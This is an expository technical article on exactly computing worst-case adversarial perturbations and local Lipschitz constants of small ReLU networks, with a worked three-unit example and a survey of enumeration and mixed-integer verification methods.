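# Exact worst-case adversarial perturbations of small neural networks

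## The worst-case perturbation problem and a small example network

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a neural network, chosen to push the output as far as possible in a harmful direction. In the usual example, from image recognition, a classifier mislabels a picture after faint noise is added. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show a pig that is labelled an airliner because of noise too faint for a person to see. Researchers mostly study such perturbations with attacks, which are searches for a damaging input. If an attack finds none, one may still exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that new classes of attack have often broken defences that looked successful when they were published. For a small enough network,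 researchers can instead compute the worst perturbation exactly and prove that no other allowed change does more harm.

### Networks, activations and norm balls

A feed-forward network is a function that turns a list of numbers x, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, into one or more output numbers through a chain of layers. Each layer consists of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation σ. Starting from a⁽⁰⁾ = x, layer k computes

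z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾,  a⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ(z⁽ᵏ⁾),

where the matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the weights and the vector b⁽ᵏ⁾ the biases. The last layer normally skips the activation, so the output is f(x) = z⁽ᴸ⁾. The layers in between are the hidden layers, and the number of units in one of them is its hidden width. Training sets the weights and biases. After that they stay fixed, and only x varies.

Most exact methods deal with one activation, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU unit is on when its input z is positive, and outputs z, and is off when z is negative, and outputs zero. Without an activation, the layers together would compute a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

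The original input is x₀ and the perturbation is δ, so the network receives x₀ + δ. A norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), these norms are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The allowed perturbations are usually those with norm at most ε, the perturbation radius, and the resulting inputs form a norm ball around x₀. In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 lets every pixel of an image change by up to 0.1 at the same time.

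Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call the norm-ball definition a simplification of human perception that is adequate when ε is small enough. Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and translations among the natural changes that a norm ball does not capture. Inputs also have a valid range. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the allowed set is the part of the ball inside that range, as Tjeng and colleagues define it.

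### Three formulations of the problem

Take a network with a single output f and a threshold t above f(x₀) that the output should not reach. The worst-case output change at radius ε is

Δ(ε) = max { f(x₀ + δ) − f(x₀) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

This measures the largest increase; for the largest decrease one solves the same problem for −f. The minimum adversarial distortion fixes the damage instead and asks for the cheapest way to cause it:

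ρ = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x₀ + δ) ≥ t }.

Finally there is a plain yes-or-no question, whether the input is robust at ε:

is f(x₀ + δ) < t for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε?

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example of each of the two optimisation problems. The first is to find how far a network that steers a car could mistakenly turn the wheel if each pixel of a camera image may be off by 5%. The second is to find the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mistake a person for a stop sign.

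An input is robust at ε exactly when f(x₀) + Δ(ε) is below t, which is also exactly when ρ is larger than ε. Robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller radius, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Binary search can therefore approximate ρ using only a program that decides whether the input is robust at a given radius. Suppose the true distortion ρ is 0.3 and the input is known not to be robust at 1, so the search starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The program returns "not robust" at 0.5, "robust" at 0.25, "not robust" at 0.375 and "not robust" at 0.3125, which places ρ between 0.25 and 0.3125 after four queries. Each query halves the interval, so its width is below 0.001 after ten.

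Bisection also finds Δ(ε), with the question changed to whether the output can exceed some value d. Each question is a full verification problem, and Strong and colleagues object that successive calls repeat much of the same heavy computation, so they build the optimisation into the verifier itself. They also note that bisection always ends when the bounds are floating-point numbers, but may never end over the real numbers.

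The definition of ρ uses the condition f ≥ t, with equality allowed, because under a strict inequality there might be no smallest perturbation, only ever smaller ones approaching a limit. *FormuEvo* (2026), which treats the problem as a test case for optimisation software, accordingly requires the wrong class to score at least as high as the true class, and minimises the ℓ1 norm of the change. In practice, reaching the boundary is enough, because one can then add a small step to cross it, as Purdue University's *Min-Distance Attacks* explains to students.

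A classifier has one output, or score, per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. What decides the prediction is therefore the difference between scores. For the correct class y and a rival class a, define

g_a(x) = f_a(x) − f_y(x).

The prediction stays the same as long as g_a is negative for every rival. Looking at the scores separately would lose information about how they vary together. Suppose that over the ball f_y = 2 + s and f_a = 1 + s, where s depends on the perturbation and ranges from −1 to 1. The correct class then scores between 1 and 3 and the rival between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, but the difference g_a is −1 everywhere, so no perturbation in the ball can change the prediction.

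The difference is also easy to handle because it is another affine function of the last hidden layer, with the weights of class a minus those of class y. A ten-class problem becomes nine single-output problems with t = 0, or one problem that takes the largest difference over all rivals. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the smallest value of f_y − f_a over all rivals and requires it to be positive. Much of the literature also minimises, so a lower bound there corresponds to an upper bound for a maximum, and vice versa.

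### The linear case

If f(x) = w·x + b, the original input drops out of the problem: f(x₀ + δ) − f(x₀) = w·δ, whatever x₀ is. The task is to make w·δ as large as possible with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The answer is

Δ(ε) = ε‖w‖∗,

where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of w. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) states the standard definition, the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ of norm at most 1, which makes the formula true almost by definition. The work lies in finding out what the dual norm is.

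For an ℓ∞ ball, each coordinate of δ can move independently by up to ε, so δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ) maximises w·δ. Coordinate i then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total is ε‖w‖₁, so the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm. For an ℓ2 ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along w. The maximiser is δ = ε·w/‖w‖₂ and the increase is ε‖w‖₂, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

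With w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation over the ℓ∞ ball is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the output by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, or ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. Over the ℓ2 ball it is (0.06, −0.08), which raises the output by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. Over the ℓ1 ball, the worst perturbation puts all of ε on the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value, giving (0, −0.1) and a rise of 0.4.

The gap between the norms grows with the number of inputs. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 inputs. If every weight has absolute value 0.01, then ‖w‖₁ = 7.84 and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 can change the output by 0.784, although no single pixel contributes more than 0.001. The ℓ2 norm of the same w is only 0.28, so an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.1 can change the output by only 0.028. Mądry and colleagues use the ℓ∞ formula to show that even a linear model has adversarial examples when it has many inputs.

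Inverting the formula solves the minimum-distortion problem. The smallest perturbation that raises a linear output by m has norm m/‖w‖∗. With w = (3, −4) and m = 1, that is about 0.143 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.2 in the ℓ2 norm. For a linear classifier, w is the difference between the weight vectors of the two classes and m is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's, so m/‖w‖∗ is the distance from the input to the decision boundary.

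### Why the formula fails when units switch

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off where its input crosses zero, which happens along a line when there are two inputs and along a hyperplane in general. These hyperplanes cut the input space into cells, and a network with one hidden layer is affine on each cell. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) uses this fact to check its numerical examples. In a deeper network the pieces have bent borders, but the network is still affine on each one. A linear piece is a region in which every ReLU keeps its state. If the whole ball lies inside one piece, the formula for the linear case holds exactly, with the gradient ∇f(x₀) in place of w.

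Once the ball extends into a second linear piece, the formula can underestimate or overestimate the worst case. For f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.1) at x₀ = 0, the unit is off and the gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no change at any radius, but the true worst-case rise at ε = 0.5 is 0.4. For f(x) = −ReLU(x + 0.1) at the same point and radius, the slope is −1, so the formula predicts that decreasing x will raise f by 0.5. The true rise is only 0.1, because the unit switches off at x = −0.1.

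For a general differentiable loss, *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derives a maximum increase of ε times the dual norm of the gradient, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than ε. The first term is a good estimate when ε is small enough, but how small depends on the network and the input, and cannot be determined from the gradient at x₀.

The worst perturbation of a linear function uses the full budget, ‖δ‖ = ε. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves that some worst perturbation of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases also has norm exactly ε, provided that the network has fewer hidden units than inputs or that the norm of x₀ is at least ε. When there are fewer units than inputs, some direction leaves the input of every unit unchanged, so one can move along it to the surface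 of the ball without changing the output. The proof for the second condition uses scaling. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the output changes at a constant rate along any ray from zero and is largest where the ray enters or leaves the ball. This condition usually holds, because real data points usually have a much larger norm than the perturbation. However, the result gives little information about where on the surface to look for a solution.

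### Attacks, certificates and exact methods

A heuristic attack finds a specific allowed perturbation, so the increase in output it achieves is a lower bound on the worst case, Δ(ε). The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the network as linear and takes one step, δ = ε·sign(∇f(x₀)) for an ℓ∞ ball. Chan (2020) gives the ℓ2 counterpart, a step of length ε along the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and moving the point back into the ball whenever it leaves. PGD is stronger than FGSM, but it can still stop at a local maximum below the global maximum.

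A certified bound is an upper bound on the worst case, with a proof that no allowed perturbation can exceed it. One way to get such a bound is to use the local Lipschitz constant K, the steepest rate at which the output can change within the ball. Since the input moves by at most ε, the output moves by at most Kε. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) applies this to classifiers and shows that a rival class can overtake a lead of m only if the vector of scores moves by at least m/√2 in Euclidean length. The minimum occurs when the leader drops by m/2 and the rival rises by m/2. With a lead of 1 and K = 5, no perturbation smaller than about 0.141 can change the prediction. The smallest perturbation that does change it may well be larger, since the output may not change at the steepest rate all the way to the boundary, or in the direction that matters.

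Suppose an attack increases the output by 0.8 and a certificate rules out any increase above 1.1. If the threshold is 0.7 above the original output, the attack proves that the input is not robust. If it is 1.2 above, the certificate proves that the input is robust. If it is 1.0 above, neither result settles the question. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) includes this third case in its definition of a verifier, which returns 1 for proved, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for inconclusive. For the minimum distortion ρ, the bounds are reversed. An attack gives an upper bound, because the perturbation it finds may be larger than necessary, and a certified radius gives a lower bound.

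The same bracketing works for a whole test set. The adversarial error is the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation, including those it gets wrong without one. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 1,000 inputs and a certificate proves 900 robust, the adversarial error lies between 5% and 10%. The 50 undecided inputs may all be robust, but an incomplete method cannot determine whether they are. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the robust inputs that such a method fails to certify as unobservable in practice.

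Given enough time and exact arithmetic, an exact method closes the gap by returning the true maximum with a proof, or by showing that no violation exists. The literature more often calls such methods complete, though usage varies a little. Strong and colleagues call an algorithm sound if its reports that the property holds are always correct, and complete if its reports of a violation are always correct. Tjeng and colleagues call a verifier complete if it can answer every query definitely given enough time, but note that under a time limit it behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some queries open. Marro and Lombardi use the term exact attack for an attack that always finds the nearest adversarial example.

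Finding the exact worst case can take a long time because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. As a compromise, *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi et al., 2026) tightens the upper and lower bounds together and stops when the gap between them falls below a chosen tolerance. Even an unfinished run gives an interval that contains the true value.

### The example network

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of three ReLU units and a single output:

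f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5) + 3 ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₂ + 0.2).

The original input is x₀ = (0, 0). The three units receive 0.5, −0.5 and 0.2, so the middle one is off and the output is 0.5 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.3. Only the units that are on contribute to the gradient, which is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1).

| Hidden unit | Input at the origin | State | Output weight | Switches where | ℓ∞ distance to the switch |
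|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | on | 1 | x₁ = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | off | 3 | x₂ − x₁ = 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.2 | on | −1 | x₂ = −0.2 | 0.2 |

The distances in the last column come from applying the linear formula to each unit's input. Unit 2 has weights (−1, 1), whose ℓ1 norm is 2, and its input must rise by 0.5 to reach the switching point, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25 is enough.

Up to ε = 0.2, no unit changes state within the ℓ∞ ball, so the worst-case increase is exactly ε‖(1, −1)‖₁ = 2ε, which the perturbation (ε, −ε) attains. Beyond that radius, the formula is not guaranteed to hold. The unit with the largest output weight is off at the origin, so it does not contribute to the gradient there.

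## Checking every linear piece of a ReLU network

When the ball extends over several linear pieces, one can find the exact worst case by listing the on/off patterns that occur in the ball, maximising the network's affine function over the part of the ball in each corresponding piece, and keeping the largest result. Each maximisation is routine because the function is affine and the region is convex. The result is exact because the pieces together cover the ball.

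### The problem on a single piece

Take a network with one hidden layer, in which unit j receives wⱼ·x + bⱼ and has output weight cⱼ. An activation pattern assigns a state to every unit, 1 for on and 0 for off. Units that are off drop out of the output, which leaves the affine function

f_s(x) = Σ cⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + constant, summed over the units that are on.

The pattern also confines x to the points where wⱼ·x + bⱼ ≥ 0 for every unit that is on and wⱼ·x + bⱼ ≤ 0 for every unit that is off. In a deeper network, fixing the states of the first layer makes the inputs of the second layer affine in x, so the states of the second layer add further linear inequalities, and so on to the last hidden layer. Neighbouring pieces share their border, which is harmless because f is continuous and both affine functions have the same value there.

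The remaining constraint is the norm ball. An ℓ∞ ball in d dimensions is defined by 2d linear inequalities, −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε, so the subproblem is a linear program, meaning a linear function to maximise subject to linear inequalities. An ℓ1 ball also gives a linear program once each coordinate has an extra variable uᵢ, with −uᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ uᵢ and the uᵢ summing to at most ε. An ℓ2 ball has a curved surface, which no finite list of linear inequalities can describe, but it is convex. Every local maximum of an affine function over the part of the piece inside the ball is therefore a global maximum, and a standard convex solver finds it.

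A linear program over a bounded region always has an optimal solution at a corner. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* that the network's extreme outputs therefore occur where switching hyperplanes meet each other or the border of the region.

The minimum adversarial distortion can be found the same way, with the objective and the constraint swapped. One minimises ‖x − x₀‖ on each piece, subject to f_s(x) ≥ t and the inequalities of the pattern, and keeps the smallest result across all pieces. Each minimisation is a linear program for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms and a convex quadratic program for the ℓ2 norm.

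For a classifier, one solves the subproblem once for each rival class, with the score difference g_a as the objective. Xu and colleagues instead propose minimising the probability that the network assigns to the true class, which is equivalent to maximising a sum of exponentials of the score differences. They conclude that the optimum is guaranteed because this sum is convex, but convexity rules out false optima only when one minimises the function. When maximising it, a solver may stop at a corner that is only locally the best. Using one affine score difference at a time avoids this problem and is enough to determine whether the predicted class can change.

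### How many pieces there are

A network with n hidden units has 2ⁿ patterns, but many of them may contradict themselves. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit contributes one line. A new line crosses the k lines already present in at most k points. These points divide it into at most k + 1 stretches, and each stretch splits one existing piece in two. Starting from a single piece, n lines therefore produce at most

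1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

pieces, which is 7 for three lines.

The same argument works in d dimensions. The earlier hyperplanes cut each new hyperplane, which has d − 1 dimensions, into cells, and each cell splits one piece of the full space in two. Adding up these splits gives at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) pieces, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n hyperplanes. For a fixed number of inputs d, the last term dominates and the total grows like nᵈ.

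In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) cite an algorithm that lists all these pieces in time of the same order, and prove that enumeration is close to the best possible in the worst case. For a deeper network with h hidden layers of at most n units each, they give a bound of order n to the power hd, which grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) summarises earlier work as showing the same growth in the maximum number of pieces.

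With few inputs, a network has far fewer pieces than the 2ⁿ possible patterns. Xu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units and counted 91 pieces in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Twenty lines can divide a plane into at most 211 pieces, whereas 20 units have 1,048,576 possible patterns. They also trained a network with two hidden layers, of 10 and 5 units. Its first layer cut the square into 20 pieces, and its second layer subdivided these into 41.

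The saving disappears when the network has at least as many inputs as hidden units, because hyperplanes in general position then produce all 2ⁿ patterns. An image classifier with 784 inputs and 40 units in its first layer can have 2⁴⁰ pieces, about a trillion, from that layer alone. Enumeration is feasible for such a network only if the ball is small enough that most units never switch state within it. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) adds that many theoretically possible pieces are very rare or lie far outside the range of inputs a system receives in operation.

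### The example network, piece by piece

The three switching lines of the example network cross at three different points, so they divide the plane into 7 pieces, the maximum for three lines. Of the 8 possible on/off patterns, the one with units 1 and 2 on and unit 3 off never occurs. If unit 1 is on, x₁ is above −0.5. If unit 2 is also on, x₂ is above x₁ + 0.5 and therefore positive, so unit 3 must be on too.

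At ε = 1, the ℓ∞ ball is the square with corners (±1, ±1), and all seven pieces extend into it. The table gives the network's affine function on each piece, its largest and smallest values in the square, and the ℓ1 norm of its gradient.

| Units that are on | f on the piece | Largest value | Smallest value | ℓ1 norm of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (contains the origin) | x₁ − x₂ + 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 2 |
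| 1, 2 and 3 | −2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | −3x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.7 | 3.3 | −0.2 | 5 |
| 2 | −3x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | x₁ + 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −x₂ − 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum over the square is 3.3, at the corner (−1, 1). The units receive −0.5, 1.5 and 1.2 there, so the output is 0 + 4.5 − 1.2. The minimum is −0.2, which f takes at every point of the segment from (−0.5, 0) to (0.5, 1), where the input to unit 2 is 0. Since f is 0.3 at the origin, the output can rise by at most 3.0 and fall by at most 0.5, so the worst-case output change is Δ(1) = 3.0.

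Over the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, the maximum is about 1.91, a rise of 1.61, and it occurs in the piece with units 2 and 3 on. The gradient there is (−3, 2), with length √13, so that piece's linear function is largest over the whole ball at (−3, 2)/√13, or about (−0.83, 0.55). This point lies in the piece, and its value is √13 − 1.7. The piece with only unit 2 on has a longer gradient, of length about 4.24, but its linear function is largest over the ball at about (−0.71, 0.71), which is outside the piece. The highest value in the part of the ball inside that piece is 0.84. No other piece exceeds 1.53.

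On the ℓ1 ball of radius 1, f reaches its maximum of 1.3 at both (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

Suppose the output must not reach 2. On the piece with units 2 and 3 on, the output reaches 2 when −3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 3.7. The smallest change in the ℓ∞ norm that achieves this moves both coordinates by 3.7/5 = 0.74, to (−0.74, 0.74), which lies in the piece. The output never reaches 2 on two of the other pieces, and the rest require a change of at least 1.1, so the minimum adversarial distortion is ρ = 0.74. In the ℓ2 norm, the minimum is 3.7/√13, about 1.03. This agrees with the maximum output over the disc of radius 1, which is just under 2.

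### Walking from piece to piece

Testing all 8 patterns by hand is easy, but testing a million or more wastes computation if only a few hundred occur. Xu and colleagues start from the piece that contains x₀ and move outwards. They store each piece as a bit string, with one bit per unit. Crossing one unit's switching hyperplane changes one bit, so the strings of neighbouring pieces differ in one position. For each neighbouring string, a linear program determines whether any point satisfies all the inequalities. If so, the piece joins a queue. The algorithm repeats this for each piece in the queue, skipping strings it has already tested, until the queue is empty.

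In the example, the walk starts at 101, with units 1 and 3 on. Flipping one bit at a time leads to 001, 111 and 100, all of which exist. From 001 the walk reaches 011 and 000. From 111 it tests 110, the missing pattern, and rejects it. From 011 it reaches 010, and no untested pattern remains. With three units, the walk still tests all eight patterns, but for the network with 20 units and 91 pieces, it needs at most 91 × 20 = 1,820 tests instead of about a million.

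The walk reaches every piece that extends into the ball. A straight line from a point in the starting piece to a point in any other such piece stays inside the ball because the ball is convex. After a small adjustment of its endpoints, the line crosses the switching hyperplanes one at a time, and each crossing is a step the walk can take. Xu and colleagues prove this using the bit strings, by showing that for any two pieces, some neighbour of the first is one bit closer to the second.

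Before the walk begins, one can discard every unit that keeps the same state over the whole ball. Xu and colleagues do this with linear programs. For an ℓ∞ ball and a single hidden layer, the dual-norm formula is enough, because unit j can switch only if |wⱼ·x₀ + bⱼ| ≤ ε‖wⱼ‖₁. At ε = 0.22, only unit 3 of the example satisfies this condition, so the ball contains two pieces. With k unstable units, the number of patterns to consider falls from 2ⁿ to at most 2ᵏ.

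In deeper networks, flipping a bit in the first layer also changes the inequalities of all later layers. Xu and colleagues therefore nest one walk inside another. For each piece of the first layer, they walk through the pieces into which the second layer divides it, and so on through the later layers.

Several other groups have built similar algorithms, which differ mainly in how they find the neighbours of a piece. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) tests each inequality of the current piece by finding how far a point could go past it while obeying all the others. If the point can get past, the inequality is a real border with a neighbour behind it; otherwise, the other inequalities already imply it. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) uses an expanding front of pieces to analyse learned control systems, and *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions,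 and Persistent Homology* (2023) labels each piece to record whether the algorithm has found all its neighbours. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) represents pieces by their corners instead of their inequalities, partly because finding shared faces by intersecting pieces in pairs is numerically unstable.

Another family of exact methods passes the input region through the network layer by layer and splits it wherever a unit switches. Strong and colleagues describe two of these methods. ExactReach works with polytopes, and NNV uses a more efficient representation called star sets. Xu and colleagues object that such a method must finish its entire computationally intensive pass before any analysis can begin. One can stop a walk at any time and keep the worst perturbation found so far, although it gives only a lower bound on Δ(ε).

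Xu and colleagues tested their walk on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. For two of the three safety properties they checked, the walk identified each violating network from the first piece it examined. For the third, it identified most of the violating networks after 10,000 pieces. They also tested an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 20 units. When each pixel could change by up to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, they found an adversarial perturbation for 11 of 50 test images. When the limit was 0.05, many images had an adversarial perturbation in the same piece as the original image, but for some the walk passed through more than 10,000 pieces before finding one.

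These tests could stop at the first violation. Plain enumeration must visit every piece to compute Δ(ε), since any unvisited piece might contain a larger value. For the minimum distortion, Xu and colleagues can shrink the search region as they go. Once the walk reaches a perturbation that meets the threshold, no larger perturbation can be the minimum, so they only need to search the ball of that size. In the example with threshold 2, the starting piece gives 1.5, the piece with all units on lowers this to 1.1, and the piece with units 2 and 3 on lowers it to 0.74. Only the part of the remaining pieces within 0.74 of the origin still needs checking.

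### The steepest slope over the pieces

The list of pieces also yields the exact local Lipschitz constant over the ball. For a network with one output, this constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient among the pieces that extend into the interior of the ball. Along a straight line between any two points of the ball, the output changes on each piece at a rate no greater than the dual norm of that piece's gradient. The overall rate between the two points is an average of the rates on the pieces, so it cannot exceed the largest dual norm. Two points inside the steepest piece attain this maximum if they lie along the direction in which the output changes fastest. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) states the result for networks with several outputs and any continuous piecewise linear activation, with a matrix norm in place of the dual norm.

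For the example with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, the answer is 6, the largest ℓ1 norm in the last column of the table. It occurs on the piece where only unit 2 is on. In the square, this piece is a small triangle with corners (−0.7, −0.2), (−1, −0.2) and (−1, −0.5).

One can also bound the constant without checking any pieces. Multiplying each unit's absolute output weight by the ℓ1 norm of its input weights and adding the results gives 1·1 + 3·2 + 1·1 = 8. The usual layer product gives a looser bound of 10, the largest of those ℓ1 norms, 2, times the sum of the absolute output weights, 5. The bound of 8 is still too high because it adds the units' effects as if all units were on and none of their effects cancelled. Unit 1 partly cancels the effect of unit 2 on x₁ when both are on, and unit 3 does the same for x₂.

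Since ε is 1, these constants limit the rise in output to 6, 8 and 10. The true worst case is 3.0, so even the bound from the exact Lipschitz constant is twice as large as it needs to be. Along the straight line from the origin to the worst corner, through the points (−t, t) for t from 0 to 1, the output first falls at rate 2, from 0.3 to −0.2 at t = 0.25. Unit 2 then switches on and the output rises at rate 4, reaching 0.8 at t = 0.5. Unit 1 switches off there, and the output rises at rate 5 to 3.3, which is 3.0 above its starting value. The Lipschitz bound corresponds to a rise at rate 6 along the whole line, but the line never enters the triangle where the slope is 6.

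A Lipschitz constant also compares any two points of the ball, whereas the worst-case change always starts from x₀. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* therefore measures the slope of each ReLU from its input at x₀. Unit 2's input is −0.5 at the origin and at most 1.5 in the square, so its input can rise by 2 but its output by only 1.5, a slope of 0.75 instead of 1. Starting from the origin, unit 2 can add at most 4.5 to the network's output, unit 1 at most 1, and unit 3 at most 0.2 by switching off, for a total of 5.7. This bound is still too high because no single perturbation achieves all three increases. Unit 1's increase requires x₁ to rise, while unit 2's full increase requires it to fall.

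Smaller balls contain fewer pieces, so the constant can fall as ε shrinks. In the example it is 2 up to ε = 0.25, 4 up to 0.5, 5 up to 0.7 and 6 beyond. A smaller constant can certify a larger radius. The output must rise by 1.7 to reach the threshold of 2, so the constant 6 for the whole square certifies robustness below a radius of 1.7/6, about 0.28. The constant 4, which is valid up to 0.5, raises the certified radius to 1.7/4 = 0.425, compared with a true distortion of 0.74.

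### Exact computation of the Lipschitz constant

Jordan and Dimakis (2020) introduced LipMIP in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*. They describe it as the first method that provably computes this constant for ReLU networks in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. LipMIP formulates the search as a mixed-integer program instead of listing the pieces. This is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1 for the state of each unit. Exact robustness checks already used such programs to represent how a network computes its output from its input. LipMIP also represents the backward computation of the gradient, and maximises the gradient's norm.

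The computed slope of a network can be wrong at points where units switch. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. But PyTorch sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, and therefore computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. A search that used this value would return the wrong Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors cannot occur if the network is in general position, which roughly means that switching boundaries do not coincide or cross in exceptional ways. Almost every choice of weights satisfies this condition.

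Exact values made it possible to measure the errors of faster estimators. The test networks had three hidden layers. Some were trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 within ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1, and others were trained on synthetic data with 10 inputs between 0 and 1.

| Method | Kind of result | Time on digits | Error on digits | Error on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm at random points | lower bound | 0.3 s | −42% | −33% |
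| CLEVER (statistics of sampled gradients) | estimate | 21 s | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0 | 0 |
| LipLP (LipMIP with fractional unit states) | upper bound | 0.2 s | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip (interval bounds on the gradient) | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| SeqLip (greedy search) | estimate | 0.02 s | +120% | +99% |
| LipSDP (semidefinite programming) | upper bound | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
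| Product of layer norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

No fast method was reliable on both tasks. The comparison somewhat disadvantages LipSDP, which bounds the slope over the whole input space and only in the ℓ2 norm. Jordan and Dimakis also followed networks through training on synthetic data. The estimators' absolute errors grew during training, so a trend in an estimate need not reflect a trend in the true constant. The exact constant also rose during training. Penalising large weights, a common way to keep a network smooth, produced a larger constant than training without a penalty, while training on FGSM perturbations was the most effective way to limit it.

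*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) extended exact computation to every p-norm, including ℓ2, and to the whole input space. The method first finds a range for each partial derivative by letting every undecided unit be anywhere between off and on. In the example, the derivative with respect to x₁ lies between −3 and 1 and that with respect to x₂ between −1 and 3, which bounds the constant by 3 + 3 = 6. This first bound is exact, but usually it is too high. When it is, the method splits the region along the switching hyperplane of one undecided unit and bounds the two parts separately. It always splits the part with the highest bound, and finishes when that part is a single linear piece. If the region contains p pieces, the search creates at most 2p − 1 parts, and usually far fewer.

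For a network with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 30 units, Bhowmick and colleagues obtained a first ℓ2 bound of 139.8 in 0.2 seconds and the exact value, 19.5, after 79 seconds. They warn that a linear programming solver may occasionally accept a pattern that does not occur, because it works with a small tolerance. This error is more serious for a Lipschitz constant than for the largest output, because the affine functions of neighbouring patterns have almost the same value near a border, but their gradients can be completely different.

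Splittgerber generalised the method to all continuous piecewise linear networks, including those with GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values of units in small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero. To check his method, he recomputed the constants that Bhowmick and colleagues had reported for four networks, and his values matched theirs to more than 10 decimal places. On wine-quality data, the computation over the whole input space took 37 seconds for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 12 units. For one with two hidden layers of 24 units, it had not finished after 12 hours.

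Restricting the input region lowers the constant and makes it much faster to compute. For the GroupSort version of the larger wine network, the global constant was 4.23 and took about six minutes to compute. When every input had to stay within 0.1 of zero, the constant was 3.32 and took 5 seconds. Within 0.4, it was 4.12 and took 136 seconds.

Splittgerber's comparison also found invalid upper bounds. On one network, LipSDP returned an upper bound of 1.30, but the exact constant was 1.74. On another, it returned 5,895, but the exact constant was 10,802. Both errors came from the numerical solution, not the theory behind the bound. Without the exact value, the first result would have looked like an unusually tight certificate.

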